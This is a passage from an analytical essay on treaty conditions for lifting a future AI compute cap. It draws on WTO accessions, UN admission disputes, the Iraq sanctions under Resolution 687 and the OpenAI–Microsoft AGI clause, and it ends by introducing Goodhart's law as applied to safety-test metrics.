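| Tariff ceilings | Fell over time for developing countries, to well below what similar countries had accepted as founders |
| Services, out of 160 categories | Entrants made commitments in about 104, against 44 for developing founders and 108 for developed ones |
| Commitments on rules | About 25 per entrant, and more for China and Taiwan |

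They concluded that members had come to demand more market access from entrants, but that it was unclear whether members were also demanding more on rules. They also warned that most entrants were former planned economies with heavily distorted trade, so members may have asked for more because there was more to fix. The services figures compare entrants with founders, so they are evidence that entrants had to concede more than founders did, but not that the demands kept rising.

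Longer waiting times alone don't show that members raised their demands, because difficult cases finish last. Suppose ten countries apply on the same day, and one is ready after a year, another after two, and so on. Each accession will take longer than the one before, even if the members' demands never change. Jones (2009), in *The political economy of WTO accession*, also found that waits had lengthened as more countries joined, and suggested that members had learned to bargain for more. This would be a ratchet effect in which members learn from one applicant what they can get from the next. But the order in which countries finish could also explain the longer waits. Jones's other findings, that tariff ceilings fell and the number of rules commitments rose, support his explanation better, although the mix of applicants was changing too.

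Later figures also suggest that the terms on rules became more demanding. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Economic Effects of WTO Accession*, Chemutai and Escaith (2017) counted 1,544 specific commitments by the 36 countries that had joined under Article XII by 2016. They averaged 43 each, compared with about 25 for most of the first 20, though the two counts may not use the same method. The 36 had waited 10.3 years on average, from 2.8 for the Kyrgyz Republic to 19.9 for Seychelles. Another 21 governments were then negotiating, including Algeria, which had applied in the 1980s. Comoros joined in August 2024, about 17 years after it applied.

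### Obligations that existing members don't have

Some entrants accept duties that go beyond the WTO's general agreements, which trade lawyers call "WTO-plus" commitments. Others give up rights that existing members keep, which are "WTO-minus" commitments. Ecuador, for example, agreed to abolish all subsidies before joining and never to bring them back. China's accession protocol contains both kinds:

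| Subject | General rule for members | What China accepted | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export taxes | Allowed | None, except on 84 listed products | Plus |
| Reviews of trade policy | Periodic | An extra review every year for eight years, and a final one by the tenth | Plus |
| Import surges | Others may restrict imports that cause "serious injury" to an industry | For 12 years, others could restrict Chinese goods that caused "market disruption", which is easier to prove | Minus |
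| Goods sold below their normal price | Importers usually compare the price with the one in the exporter's home market | For 15 years, importers could disregard Chinese prices | Minus |

China's export tax commitment was stricter than it looked. When China later cited environmental reasons for taxing exports of raw materials and rare earths, WTO judges ruled that its accession protocol didn't allow it to rely on the usual environmental exceptions. Most other members could have taxed the same exports without an exception.

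Evenett and Primo Braga caution that people disagree about how many commitments are WTO-plus, because the count depends on how they read the general agreements. Some WTO-plus commitments only require a country to report to other members, while others limit what its government can do for decades.

### Which applicants get easier terms

Countries with more valuable markets have had to open them further to join the World Trade Organization. *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) found this by examining eighteen recent entrants product by product, using a classification of about five thousand types of goods. It controlled for differences between the countries and for how heavily each had protected a product before joining. The result suggests that accession is not mainly a test of whether a country is ready to follow trade rules, because the terms would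 then depend on the country's trade policies.

In ordinary trade talks, a country with a valuable market can win concessions by offering access to it. A WTO applicant can't, because existing members don't have to lower their own tariffs in return. Pelc also found that members demanded less of the poorest applicants and that the richest used their greater expertise to negotiate better terms, so middle-income countries got the strictest.

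Davis and Wilf studied the length of negotiations for 80 applicants between 1948 and 2014, 62 of which had joined by 2014. Their model estimates how various factors relate to a waiting country's chance of joining in a given year. Because it includes countries that were still waiting, it avoids much of the problem with comparing only finished accessions.

Countries that voted more like the United States in the UN General Assembly joined faster. On a scale from −100 to 100, each extra point of similarity was associated with a 1.1 percent higher chance of joining in a given year. In a related part of the study, the lower and upper quartiles are 38 points apart, which implies that a country at the upper quartile had about a 50 percent higher chance than one at the lower (1.011³⁸ ≈ 1.5). More democratic countries also joined faster, by 3.7 percent per point on a 21-point scale, though the evidence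 for this was weaker. Neither a country's openness to trade nor how much it traded with members had a statistically reliable effect.

Davis and Wilf acknowledge that such data can't establish causation. Some countries with unfriendly voting records may also have been slow themselves. Iran, for example, took four years to submit its memorandum after it got a working party. Still, similar foreign policies predicted quick entry better than open trade did, which fits poorly with the official picture of accession.

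Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, argues that members join working parties to keep the option of delaying an applicant or getting concessions from it. He expects this especially of members that sell similar exports or whose trade with the applicant makes up a large share of their income, and he tests the idea on working parties since 1968. Even if he is right about who joins, membership isn't evidence of stalling, because a government with a lot of trade at stake also has the best reason to check an applicant's promises.

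### Vanuatu's seventeen years

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with roughly 200,000 people at the time, began its accession in July 1995. *Vanuatu's suspended accession bid*, edited by Gallagher, Low and Stoler (2011), reports that the country's policy of protecting local producers was failing and all its neighbours and main trading partners were WTO members. In 1997 Vanuatu adopted a broad reform programme that included lower trade barriers.

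Vanuatu had no income tax and relied heavily on import duties, so the dispute about tariffs was also about how to fund the government. The United States objected to its high tariffs on alcohol, tobacco and weapons. Vanuatu offered to cap the tariffs on tobacco and weapons at 50 percent, freeze those on alcohol at their existing rates, and add equal taxes on local and imported goods. American exporters had little to gain in such a small market. The larger worry seems to have been that other applicants would ask for the same treatment.

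The working party held what was meant to be its final meeting on 29 October 2001, but an archived page, WTO's *Vanuatu*, notes that the deal had not gone to the General Council for approval. Ministers could have admitted Vanuatu along with China at their Doha conference the following month, but Vanuatu's government asked for more time. Oxfam's *Make Extortion History* attributes the halt to the harsh terms on offer. The reforms weren't helping the economy either. Income per person was no higher in 2003 than in 1998, and exports had fallen by 40 percent.

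Vanuatu's cabinet agreed to restart the accession process thirteen years after the country applied, according to WTO Center's *Vanuatu re-ignites WTO accession process* (2011). Expatica's *Key WTO panel endorses Vanuatu membership* reports that the working party endorsed new terms in 2011. The Pacific Institute of Public Policy (2012) wrote that critics in Vanuatu saw the deal as a surrender to powerful global interests, while supporters considered it a mature policy of engagement. Parliament ratified the deal, and Vanuatu became a member in August 2012.

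Vanuatu itself chose to stop the process for about seven of those seventeen years. Its final tariff ceilings average about 40 percent, much higher than most entrants got, which fits Pelc's finding that members demand less of the poorest applicants. There is little sign that members increased their demands just as Vanuatu was about to meet them. But because no rule defined what members could fairly demand, its government could not easily tell in 2001 whether holding out would bring better terms or only a longer wait.

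### Reasons for asking a lot

GATT members lowered their tariffs through eight rounds of negotiations over nearly fifty years, and a new WTO member benefits from all of those cuts at once. If it had to offer only what the founders offered in 1947, it would benefit from the later cuts without matching them. This is a good argument for asking an entrant to match what similar members have accepted by now, but not for WTO-plus terms, which ask for more than that.

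As in the European Union, existing members lose most of their bargaining power once a country has joined. *China and the World Trade Organisation* (Mavroidis and Sapir, 2019) counts 38 meetings of China's working party between 1987 and 2001. Its members worried about government influence over state-owned companies, subsidies, and laws that foreigners could not find or read. Mavroidis and Sapir argue that nearly twenty years later, WTO rules still can't deal with many of the complaints about China. If they are right, the problem was more that members left out some of the most important terms than that they asked for too much.

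Strict terms can also help a government that wants to reform, because domestic lobbies find it harder to reverse a change promised to more than a hundred other countries. According to Chemutai and Escaith, applicants passed an average of about 81 laws and regulations each before 2000 and about 300 each since 2012. They found that membership raised developing economies' trade, relative to the size of those economies, by more than earlier studies had estimated. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, found no trade gains for countries that had done little or nothing to join. Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini (2021), in *Committing to Grow*, found that accession reforms increased growth in developing countries.

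These studies can't fully rule out that governments willing to accept strict terms were already more serious about reform. The gains also vary. Evenett and Primo Braga report that after joining, Bulgaria and Ecuador sold more of their existing products in markets they already served, but membership did not help them take those products into new markets.

Some applicants consider membership worthwhile even on demanding terms. Sok Siphana, who led Cambodia's accession, told Conway that "the pluses outweigh the minuses". Evenett suggests that members' demands are "tough love" if membership is worth the concessions and a power play if it isn't. This test is useful for deciding whether a country should join, but not for judging whether members have treated it fairly, because an applicant facing hold-up may find even an unfair demand worth accepting.

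### Limits for the poorest applicants

In December 2002 the members agreed on guidelines for least-developed countries, the United Nations' category for the poorest states. Members were to exercise restraint when seeking concessions and to take account of what least-developed members had already accepted. The guidelines contained no numbers, so a member could ask for a great deal and still claim to be restrained. Oxfam saw no sign that they were influencing the negotiations.

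In July 2012 the members added benchmarks:

- a ceiling averaging 50 percent for tariffs on agricultural products
- a ceiling averaging 35 percent on other goods, with up to 5 percent of product categories exempt from any ceiling
- no commitments on services beyond those of existing least-developed members

An applicant could now compare a demand with a number. But the benchmarks set no maximum for commitments on rules and no deadline for finishing, and the final decision still required consensus. Rulings by the WTO's judges take effect unless every member objects, but only members can bring a case, so an applicant couldn't challenge a member there for ignoring the benchmarks.

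Any effect on later accessions is hard to see. By Chemutai and Escaith's totals, the nine least-developed entrants made an average of 27 specific commitments each, compared with 48 for the others. But members were already more lenient towards the poorest before 2012, as Evenett and Primo Braga saw in the tariffs of Nepal and Cambodia. Liberia and Afghanistan, which joined in 2016, accepted tariff ceilings averaging below 30 percent on non-agricultural goods, although the benchmark allowed 35. They may have wanted low tariffs for their own reasons, or members may have kept asking for them.

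The nine also waited longer, averaging 12.75 years against 9.5 for the others. Members did not cause all of the delay. A US government page, *Accessions of Least Developed Countries*, records that Afghanistan's working party began in December 2004 but that its memorandum was not ready for circulation until April 2009. Small governments often lack the trade lawyers and officials to answer hundreds of questions, and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) describes how this strained ministries in Tonga, Samoa and Vanuatu.

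### Leaving lift conditions to later negotiation

An AI treaty that imposed a cap now and left the conditions for lifting it until later, as Finke recommends, would leave the terms open much as Article XII does. Postponement is easier to defend for AI than for trade, because nobody yet knows how to test whether a superintelligence would be safe, while tariffs are well understood. But while Vanuatu could leave its accession talks for seven years and go on trading much as before, a state under a compute cap would remain restricted for as long as the talks lasted, and the incumbents might be in no hurry to finish them.

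The signatories could still agree at the start on a deadline for writing the conditions, on what happens to the cap if they miss it, and on ruling out demands unrelated to AI safety. They could do this without knowing what the right safety test will be. None of it would commit them to lifting the cap before they thought that was safe, unless they chose to let the cap lapse at the deadline.

Such limits would help with the problem Vanuatu had over alcohol and tobacco. If Brazil asked permission for a harmless medical training run, the United States or China might refuse because larger countries would then ask for the same. A rule that defined which runs and which countries qualify would let them approve Brazil's run without setting a wider precedent. The 2012 benchmarks did this for tariffs by reserving the generous ceilings for the poorest countries.

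Those countries accounted for very little of world trade, which probably made it easier for members to limit their own demands. Pelc's findings suggest that an outsider with many chips or a large market would face much tougher bargaining. Its best chance to get the incumbents to limit their demands would be before it signs, while they still need its agreement to the cap.

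## Ambiguous terms and the power to interpret them

An outsider that gets its conditions in writing before it signs still depends on whoever interprets them, and a reinterpretation is harder to prove than a changed number or an added demand. International law has rules against the worst abuses, but they help most when whoever interprets the terms must justify the decision to someone who can overrule it, and few treaty bodies are subject to that kind of review.

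### One survey, two verdicts

"Broad scientific consensus", one of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, leaves several choices to the judge:

- **Whose opinion counts.** It could be everyone who publishes on machine learning, only specialists in AI safety, or national academies of science with one vote each. Somebody also has to decide whether to include employees of AI companies, who may know the most and have the most to gain.
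- **What share is a consensus.** More than half, two thirds and nearly everyone are all defensible, and the share also depends on how the judge treats people who give no opinion.
- **Which question they answer.** The statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". A researcher may think that a careful laboratory could do it safely and still expect the actual laboratories to cut corners.

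A measure of consensus can depend heavily on whether it counts missing opinions. When John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers in 2013, about two thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of those that took one, 97 percent agreed that humans were. Counting every paper would have lowered the figure to about 33 percent. Cook's team had a good reason to leave out the papers that took no position, since scientists rarely restate what they consider settled, but a government that disliked the result could have insisted on the lower figure.

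Suppose that 1,000 researchers answer a survey about superintelligence, and that 200 of them specialise in safety. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Say it can be done safely | Say it will be done safely |
|---|---|---|
| 800 other machine-learning researchers | 720 (90%) | 520 (65%) |
| 200 safety specialists | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| All 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 560 (56%) |

A government that wants to lift the prohibition can argue that a broad consensus means agreement across the whole field, and that scientists are experts on what is possible rather than on how companies will behave. It can then report 84 percent and declare the condition met. A government that wants to keep the prohibition can report 20 percent by arguing that only specialists are competent to judge safety and that the statement is about what will happen.

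Part of the wording supports each government. "Broad" fits the whole field better than 200 specialists, and "will be done" fits the stricter question. Together they give 56 percent, which is a consensus if the judge requires more than half, but not if the judge requires two thirds. The two groups, two questions and two thresholds allow eight readings of the survey, and four of them lift the prohibition.

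The judge's past practice would help show whether it acted honestly. If it had reported the whole field's answers for six years while they were unfavourable, then switched to the specialists in the year those answers reached 84 percent, outsiders would have good reason to complain. Even then, the judge might have a decent explanation, for example that AI companies had hired most of the field in the meantime.

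### What treaty law asks of an interpreter

The basic rule is in Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Parties must interpret a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. China has joined the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts most of its rules on interpretation as customary law, so both judges in the MIRI draft would have to work with them.

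Ordinary meaning rules out some readings of the survey. Nobody could claim in good faith that "broad" means unanimous, or that a vote of cabinet ministers is scientific. But ordinary meaning doesn't settle which of the two governments' readings above is right, because both fit it. Purpose doesn't settle it either, because an agreement to prevent a catastrophe seems to favor the cautious reading, while a clause about lifting the prohibition presumably exists so that somebody can lift it one day.

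Under Article 31, interpreters must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since they signed it, if that practice shows that they agree on what it means. The meaning of a term can therefore change legally, with everyone's consent. The need for agreement protects outsiders from an interpretation that the incumbents adopt on their own, but it also gives outsiders a reason to object early. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a party's silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A country that said nothing when the judge first polled only specialists might struggle to object ten years later.

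The parties can also write a clause that leaves its interpretation to one of them. Lawyers call such clauses self-judging, and they usually contain phrases like "it considers" or "if it decides". The Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause, which resembles the one in the MIRI draft, lets each state decide for itself whether events are extraordinary enough. In an AI agreement, adding a few such words to a lift condition could let the incumbent choose whether to lift the restrictions.

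A trade dispute provided the fullest test of how much freedom such words give. In 2016 Russia required lorries and trains travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter Russia through Belarus, and it banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia relied on Article XXI of the GATT, under which a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia argued that it alone could judge whether the exception applied. The United States, though not a party to the dispute, also argued that the WTO panel could not review the matter.

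According to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a law-journal note on the case, no WTO panel had ruled on the exception before. In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the three panellists rejected the claim that the clause was totally self-judging and divided it into parts:

| Element of the exception | Who decides | How closely the panel checks |
|---|---|---|
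| Whether there was a war or emergency | The panel | Fully, on the evidence |
| What the state's essential security interests are | The state | It must act in good faith and describe the interests well enough to show they are genuine |
| Whether the action was necessary to protect them | The state | The action must not be implausible as a way of protecting those interests |

The panel added that a state has to explain itself in more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Russia had explained very little. It described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. But the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and the panel found Russia's account "minimally satisfactory" and ruled in Russia's favour.

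A panel can check whether the stated circumstances exist, but if they do, it asks very little about motive. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the ruling, found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and argued that these cast doubt on Russia's good faith. Such a measure can still pass a plausibility test because a state may have both a commercial motive and a plausible security reason.

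Under a compute cap, this test would be even easier to pass. A government could refuse to lift the cap on the grounds that superintelligence threatens its security, a claim many scientists share. An outsider challenging the refusal would have a better chance if the clause also required a fact that others could check, such as a serious AI incident in the previous year.

Winning a ruling may not be enough, either. In December 2022, other WTO panels ruled that the American tariffs on steel and aluminium were not a response to the required kind of emergency. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the appeal kept the rulings from taking effect.

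### A closed list of conditions at the United Nations

Unlike the WTO, the United Nations has a short list of conditions for new members. Article 4 of its Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and that the Organization judges able and willing to carry them out. An applicant needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, and then two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly.

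In 1947 the Soviet Union refused to support UN membership for Italy and Finland unless Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were also admitted. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could legally make its consent depend on conditions not in Article 4 of the UN Charter, such as the admission of other states.

In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that members may not add to the Charter's conditions for admission. The judges counted five conditions: an applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out and be willing to do so. They held that this list was exhaustive, so a state that meets all five is qualified. The majority relied on the natural meaning of "open to" in the Charter, and argued that any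 other reading would give members "an indefinite and practically unlimited power of discretion".

An outsider under an AI treaty would want this ruling, since it makes the listed conditions sufficient as well as necessary. But the majority also accepted that the conditions are "very wide and very elastic", and that a member may consider any factor it can reasonably and in good faith connect with them. The majority treated the reasons in a member's mind when it votes as "obviously subject to no control", so its answer covered only what a member says about its vote.

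A government would therefore break the rule if it announced an extra condition, but nobody could show a breach if it kept the condition to itself. The Soviet Union had been open about wanting a trade. Western governments, meanwhile, were opposing the admission of Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania over their human rights records and conduct towards other states, which they could connect to the requirements that members be peace-loving and willing to carry out the Charter. These objections may well have been sincere, but Western governments also had a Cold War reason to keep Soviet allies out, and the opinion gave nobody a way to tell which reason lay behind their opposition.

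Four of the six dissenters, Jules Basdevant, Bohdan Winiarski, Arnold McNair and John Read, argued in a joint opinion that Article 4 forbids members to admit a state that fails the conditions but doesn't oblige them to admit one that meets them. The Charter gives the decision to two political bodies, they reasoned, and such bodies weigh political considerations. Members still had to act in good faith and in keeping with the purposes of the United Nations, but within those limits they could refuse a qualified applicant. The majority replied that a body's political character doesn't release it from the treaty that created it.

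The dissenters gave a more accurate account of how governments vote. But if they were right about the law, a qualified applicant had no legal claim. The majority gave applicants a legal argument but no way to enforce it, because advisory opinions don't bind the states concerned and no court can vote in the Security Council.

The vetoes continued. Some governments proposed that the Assembly admit states without the Council's recommendation, but in 1950 the Court ruled that out too. After Indonesia joined that September, the United Nations admitted no new members for more than five years, although Ireland, Portugal and Jordan had been waiting since 1946.

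The governments broke the deadlock with the kind of trade that the Court had declared unlawful. In December 1955 the Assembly asked the Council to consider 18 applications together. Nationalist China, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union retaliated with its own vetoes. A day later a smaller package passed, and 16 states joined at once, including Italy, Finland, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The Council voted on each state separately, which respected the form of the 1948 opinion, but everybody knew that the votes depended on one another.

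Most of those applicants probably gained more from the trade than from being legally in the right for seven years. Nobody seriously disputed that Japan qualified, but the Soviet Union kept it out for another year in answer to the veto on Mongolia. Mongolia had to wait until 1961. If an AI council approved training runs by consensus, its members could make similar trades, with the United States accepting a Chinese partner's request only if China accepted an American partner's. That would break deadlocks, but approval would depend less and less on whether a particular run was safe.

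### Greece loses in court and keeps its veto

North Macedonia later had a written promise from the state that was blocking it, which was stronger than the general charter the judges interpreted in 1948. In the Interim Accord of 1995, Greece agreed not to object to its neighbour's applications to join international organisations, provided the organisation referred to it as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, the allies nevertheless decided to invite the country only after it settled the name dispute, as Greece had demanded. North Macedonia took Greece to the International Court of Justice.

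The case depended partly on the words "to be referred to in". Greece argued that it could object because its neighbour would keep calling itself the Republic of Macedonia inside NATO. The judges held that the exception concerned what the organisation called the country, not what the country called itself. They pointed out that both sides had understood this when they negotiated the accord, and that the country had used its own name in other organisations for years. In December 2011 they ruled by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise.

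This is about as good a result as an outsider can hope for. The promise was specific, the Court had jurisdiction, and the judges rejected a strained reading almost unanimously. Skopje also asked the Court to order Greece not to object again. The Court refused, saying it must presume that a state will act in good faith once it knows its conduct was wrongful.

On the day of the judgment, NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said it did not affect the allies' Bucharest decision, and the allies repeated that decision at their Chicago summit in May 2012. Their position had some legal basis, since the promise bound Greece but not NATO, and the other allies had adopted the name condition as their own. The country joined NATO in March 2020, more than eight years after winning its case and only after changing its name.

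The judgment may have slightly improved Skopje's bargaining position in the later talks, but it's hard to find a concession that resulted from it. Greece could have complied by dropping its objection, but it had little reason to because the Court set no penalty for maintaining it. In the terms of the worked example, the ruling imposed part of a one-off penalty for bad reputation, most of which Greece had already incurred in 2008.

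### Iraq and paragraph 22

Greece never claimed that the Interim Accord was irrelevant. In the dispute over sanctions on Iraq, the most powerful party judging compliance said in advance that meeting the written condition would not be enough to have the sanctions lifted.

The UN banned almost all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire, with different conditions for lifting the bans on Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, "shall have no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation fund and agreed that Iraq had completed a list of disarmament steps. These included destroying its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision, and giving up its nuclear materials. Under paragraph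 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days in light of the government's "policies and practices", including whether it had implemented all the relevant resolutions.

Paragraph 22 is unusually close to a proper lift condition. It names the steps, and the promised result is automatic once they are complete. Its weak point is the phrase "upon Council agreement". Graham-Brown (1995), in *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, quotes the legal scholar Ian Johnstone's description of the result as a reverse veto, in which the sanctions would stay until all five permanent members decided that Iraq had met the objectives, as each member defined them. A veto normally stops the Council from acting, but because these sanctions continued by default, a single permanent member could use it to keep them in place.

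By early 1995 the five permanent members were openly divided. Russia, France and China thought Iraq was coming close to meeting paragraph 22. The United States and Britain insisted on compliance with all relevant resolutions, the test in paragraph 21. Some members took these to include Resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its own people, which had no precise criteria for compliance. American officials also said they didn't believe the Iraqi government could survive if it stopped repressing civilians. If they were right, Saddam Hussein could satisfy the condition only by losing power, so he had no reason to try. According to Graham-Brown, the United States had made clear that it wanted to keep the sanctions even if it was obviously "moving the goalposts".

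The governments on the other side had their own interests. Russia wanted Iraq to repay large debts, and both Russia and France were discussing access to new oil fields.

Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, made the American position explicit in *Policy Speech on Iraq*, delivered at Georgetown University on 26 March 1997 (Albright, 1997). She said the United States did "not agree with the nations who argue" that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. She said Iraq had to prove its "peaceful intentions" by complying with every resolution that applied to it, but added that the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions "will never be peaceful".

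Together, those statements describe a condition that Iraq's government could not meet whatever it did. A new government might have got sanctions lifted, but Albright had further requirements for it, including two that paragraph 22 does not mention: respect for minorities and freedom from undue Iranian influence.

The next day Iraq's ambassador protested to the Security Council. In the Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), he quoted paragraph 22 and argued that Albright had contradicted it. The wording supported him better, although the American reading had some basis. The resolution's preamble mentions the need for assurance of Iraq's peaceful intentions, and lawyers count a preamble as part of the context. In paragraph 28 the Council also agreed to review the paragraph 22 ban regularly in light of Iraq's compliance with the whole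 resolution. But if these passages made every other obligation a condition for buying Iraqi oil, the Council would have had no reason to write two separate tests.

It's less clear that the United States shifted its position after 1991. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, said that May, five weeks after the Council adopted the resolution, that sanctions would remain until Saddam Hussein was gone. The United States seems to have voted for one condition while intending to apply another. For an outsider that relied on the text, the effect was much the same as if the condition had changed later.

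### Whether Iraq had met the condition anyway

American and British diplomats could also argue, within the terms of paragraph 22, that Iraq had not verifiably disarmed. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) gave them plenty of evidence. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation into the war, UNSCOM reported in April 1997 that Iraq had tried to falsify evidence of missile destruction, and that inspectors had found four complete missile engines Iraq had never declared. In June Iraq denied inspectors access to three sites.

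That October, Britain's ambassador to the UN, John Weston, told the Council that it had heard only "lies and empty promises" for six and a half years. He argued that the Council could not even consider whether Iraq had met the demands on weapons until Iraq told the whole truth. His American colleague, Bill Richardson, described a record of harassment, obstruction and deception, and rejected giving Iraq credit for partial compliance, saying it was either in compliance or in breach. China's ambassador had said in June that Iraq had "basically maintained its co-operation" and that the Council should consider lifting sanctions gradually.

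Weston's argument is much stronger than Albright's. He was applying the written condition to the facts, and Iraq could in principle have answered him by opening its files, whereas Albright was saying that the files would make no difference.

Her speech may also have made Iraq less cooperative. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until July 1997, told the Iraq Inquiry that Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had responded by warning him that persuading Saddam Hussein to cooperate would now be close to impossible. Ekéus considered the speech "destructive" and said that by that spring the inspectors were months rather than years from being able to report that Iraq had disarmed. From the middle of the year Iraq became more confrontational, as the external incentives model would predict for a government that no longer expected a reward.

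Ekéus was looking back fourteen years later, and his report at the time was less optimistic. Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991, so the speech can't explain most of its behaviour, and Aziz had an interest in blaming Washington. Still, it's hard to see what the United States gained by announcing that disarmament would not get the sanctions lifted.

After the invasion of 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq did this without the supervision that Resolution 687 required, then lied about much of what it had possessed. It may have come close to fulfilling the purpose of the condition for most of the 1990s while still breaching its terms. Inspectors could not confirm what Iraq had destroyed because it had disposed of much of the evidence. A laboratory that deleted a dangerous model without witnesses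 would have the same difficulty proving the deletion.

In December 1999 the Council made a more modest offer in Resolution 1284, saying it intended to suspend the trade bans if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body for 120 days. The suspension would lapse every 120 days unless the Council renewed it, so a single permanent member could have ended it by blocking a renewal. Russia, China and France abstained, partly because they found the terms too vague, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors in for almost three years. The Council lifted the main trade sanctions in May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown the government.

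An AI treaty is likely to contain conditions that, like "peaceful intentions", concern an attitude as much as an action. One example is the MIRI paper's requirement that a global AI project proceed "with due caution". A project can publish its tests and admit inspectors, but a judge who distrusts the people running it can always say they are only pretending to be careful.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

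AI companies have already tried to attach large consequences to an ambiguous term. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years afterwards, Microsoft's commercial rights were to end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies changed the arrangement.

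OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That might be precise enough for a mission statement, but the parties to a contract would have to agree on what share of work is "most", whether to measure it by jobs or by wages, and whether a system that needs a human to check its output is highly autonomous. OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. The board had an interest in declaring AGI early, because a declaration would free OpenAI from Microsoft, while Microsoft would gain from every year of delay.

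In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a very different test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with the ability to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This test looks more precise than the Charter and gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration, but it measured profit rather than how much work a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that can't do most jobs, or build a system that can do most jobs and earn little because competitors sell the same thing cheaply. The test also left room for argument, since a system's "ability" to generate profits is a forecast until somebody has earned them.

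Microsoft could hardly complain that OpenAI had moved the goalposts, because Microsoft had agreed to the definition. But outsiders who had read the Charter and assumed that AGI meant the same thing in OpenAI's contracts would have been wrong, and the documents showing otherwise were private.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on the panel's decision.

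On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but two months later they gave both up. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had. No panel is known to have ruled on a declaration of AGI before then.

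The timing turned out well for both companies, because when GPT-6 Astra's scores set off an argument about AGI that September, none of the payments between them depended on the outcome.

They had some advantages over states. There were only two of them, each had something to trade, and both stood to lose from years of litigation over a definition. Only money and market position were at stake, so they could accept replacing the test with fixed dates unrelated to what the technology could do. Governments could just as easily write an end date into a compute cap, but they would then have to let the cap lapse on that day whether or not anyone had learned to control a superintelligence.

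## Goodhart's law and the honest revision of a gamed metric

Treaty drafters who want neither a vague term nor a fixed date could use a number, since 10²⁴ FLOP leaves much less to interpret than "broad scientific consensus". But people who gain from reaching a number find ways to reach it that don't serve its purpose. They will go on gaming the number if nobody can revise it, but an incumbent with the power to revise it can cite gaming as a reason for delay even when it really just likes the restriction.

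### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described the underlying problem in 1975. British officials had relied on a steady statistical relationship between interest rates and demand for money, but it broke down when they tried to use it to control the money supply. Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern of this kind "will tend to collapse" once officials lean on it to control something. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

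In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways a metric can fail when it is used as a target. They imagine a regulator that can't observe what it cares about, so it accepts anything that scores above a cutoff on a substitute measure. A safety test works the same way when passing it is a condition for lifting an AI restriction.

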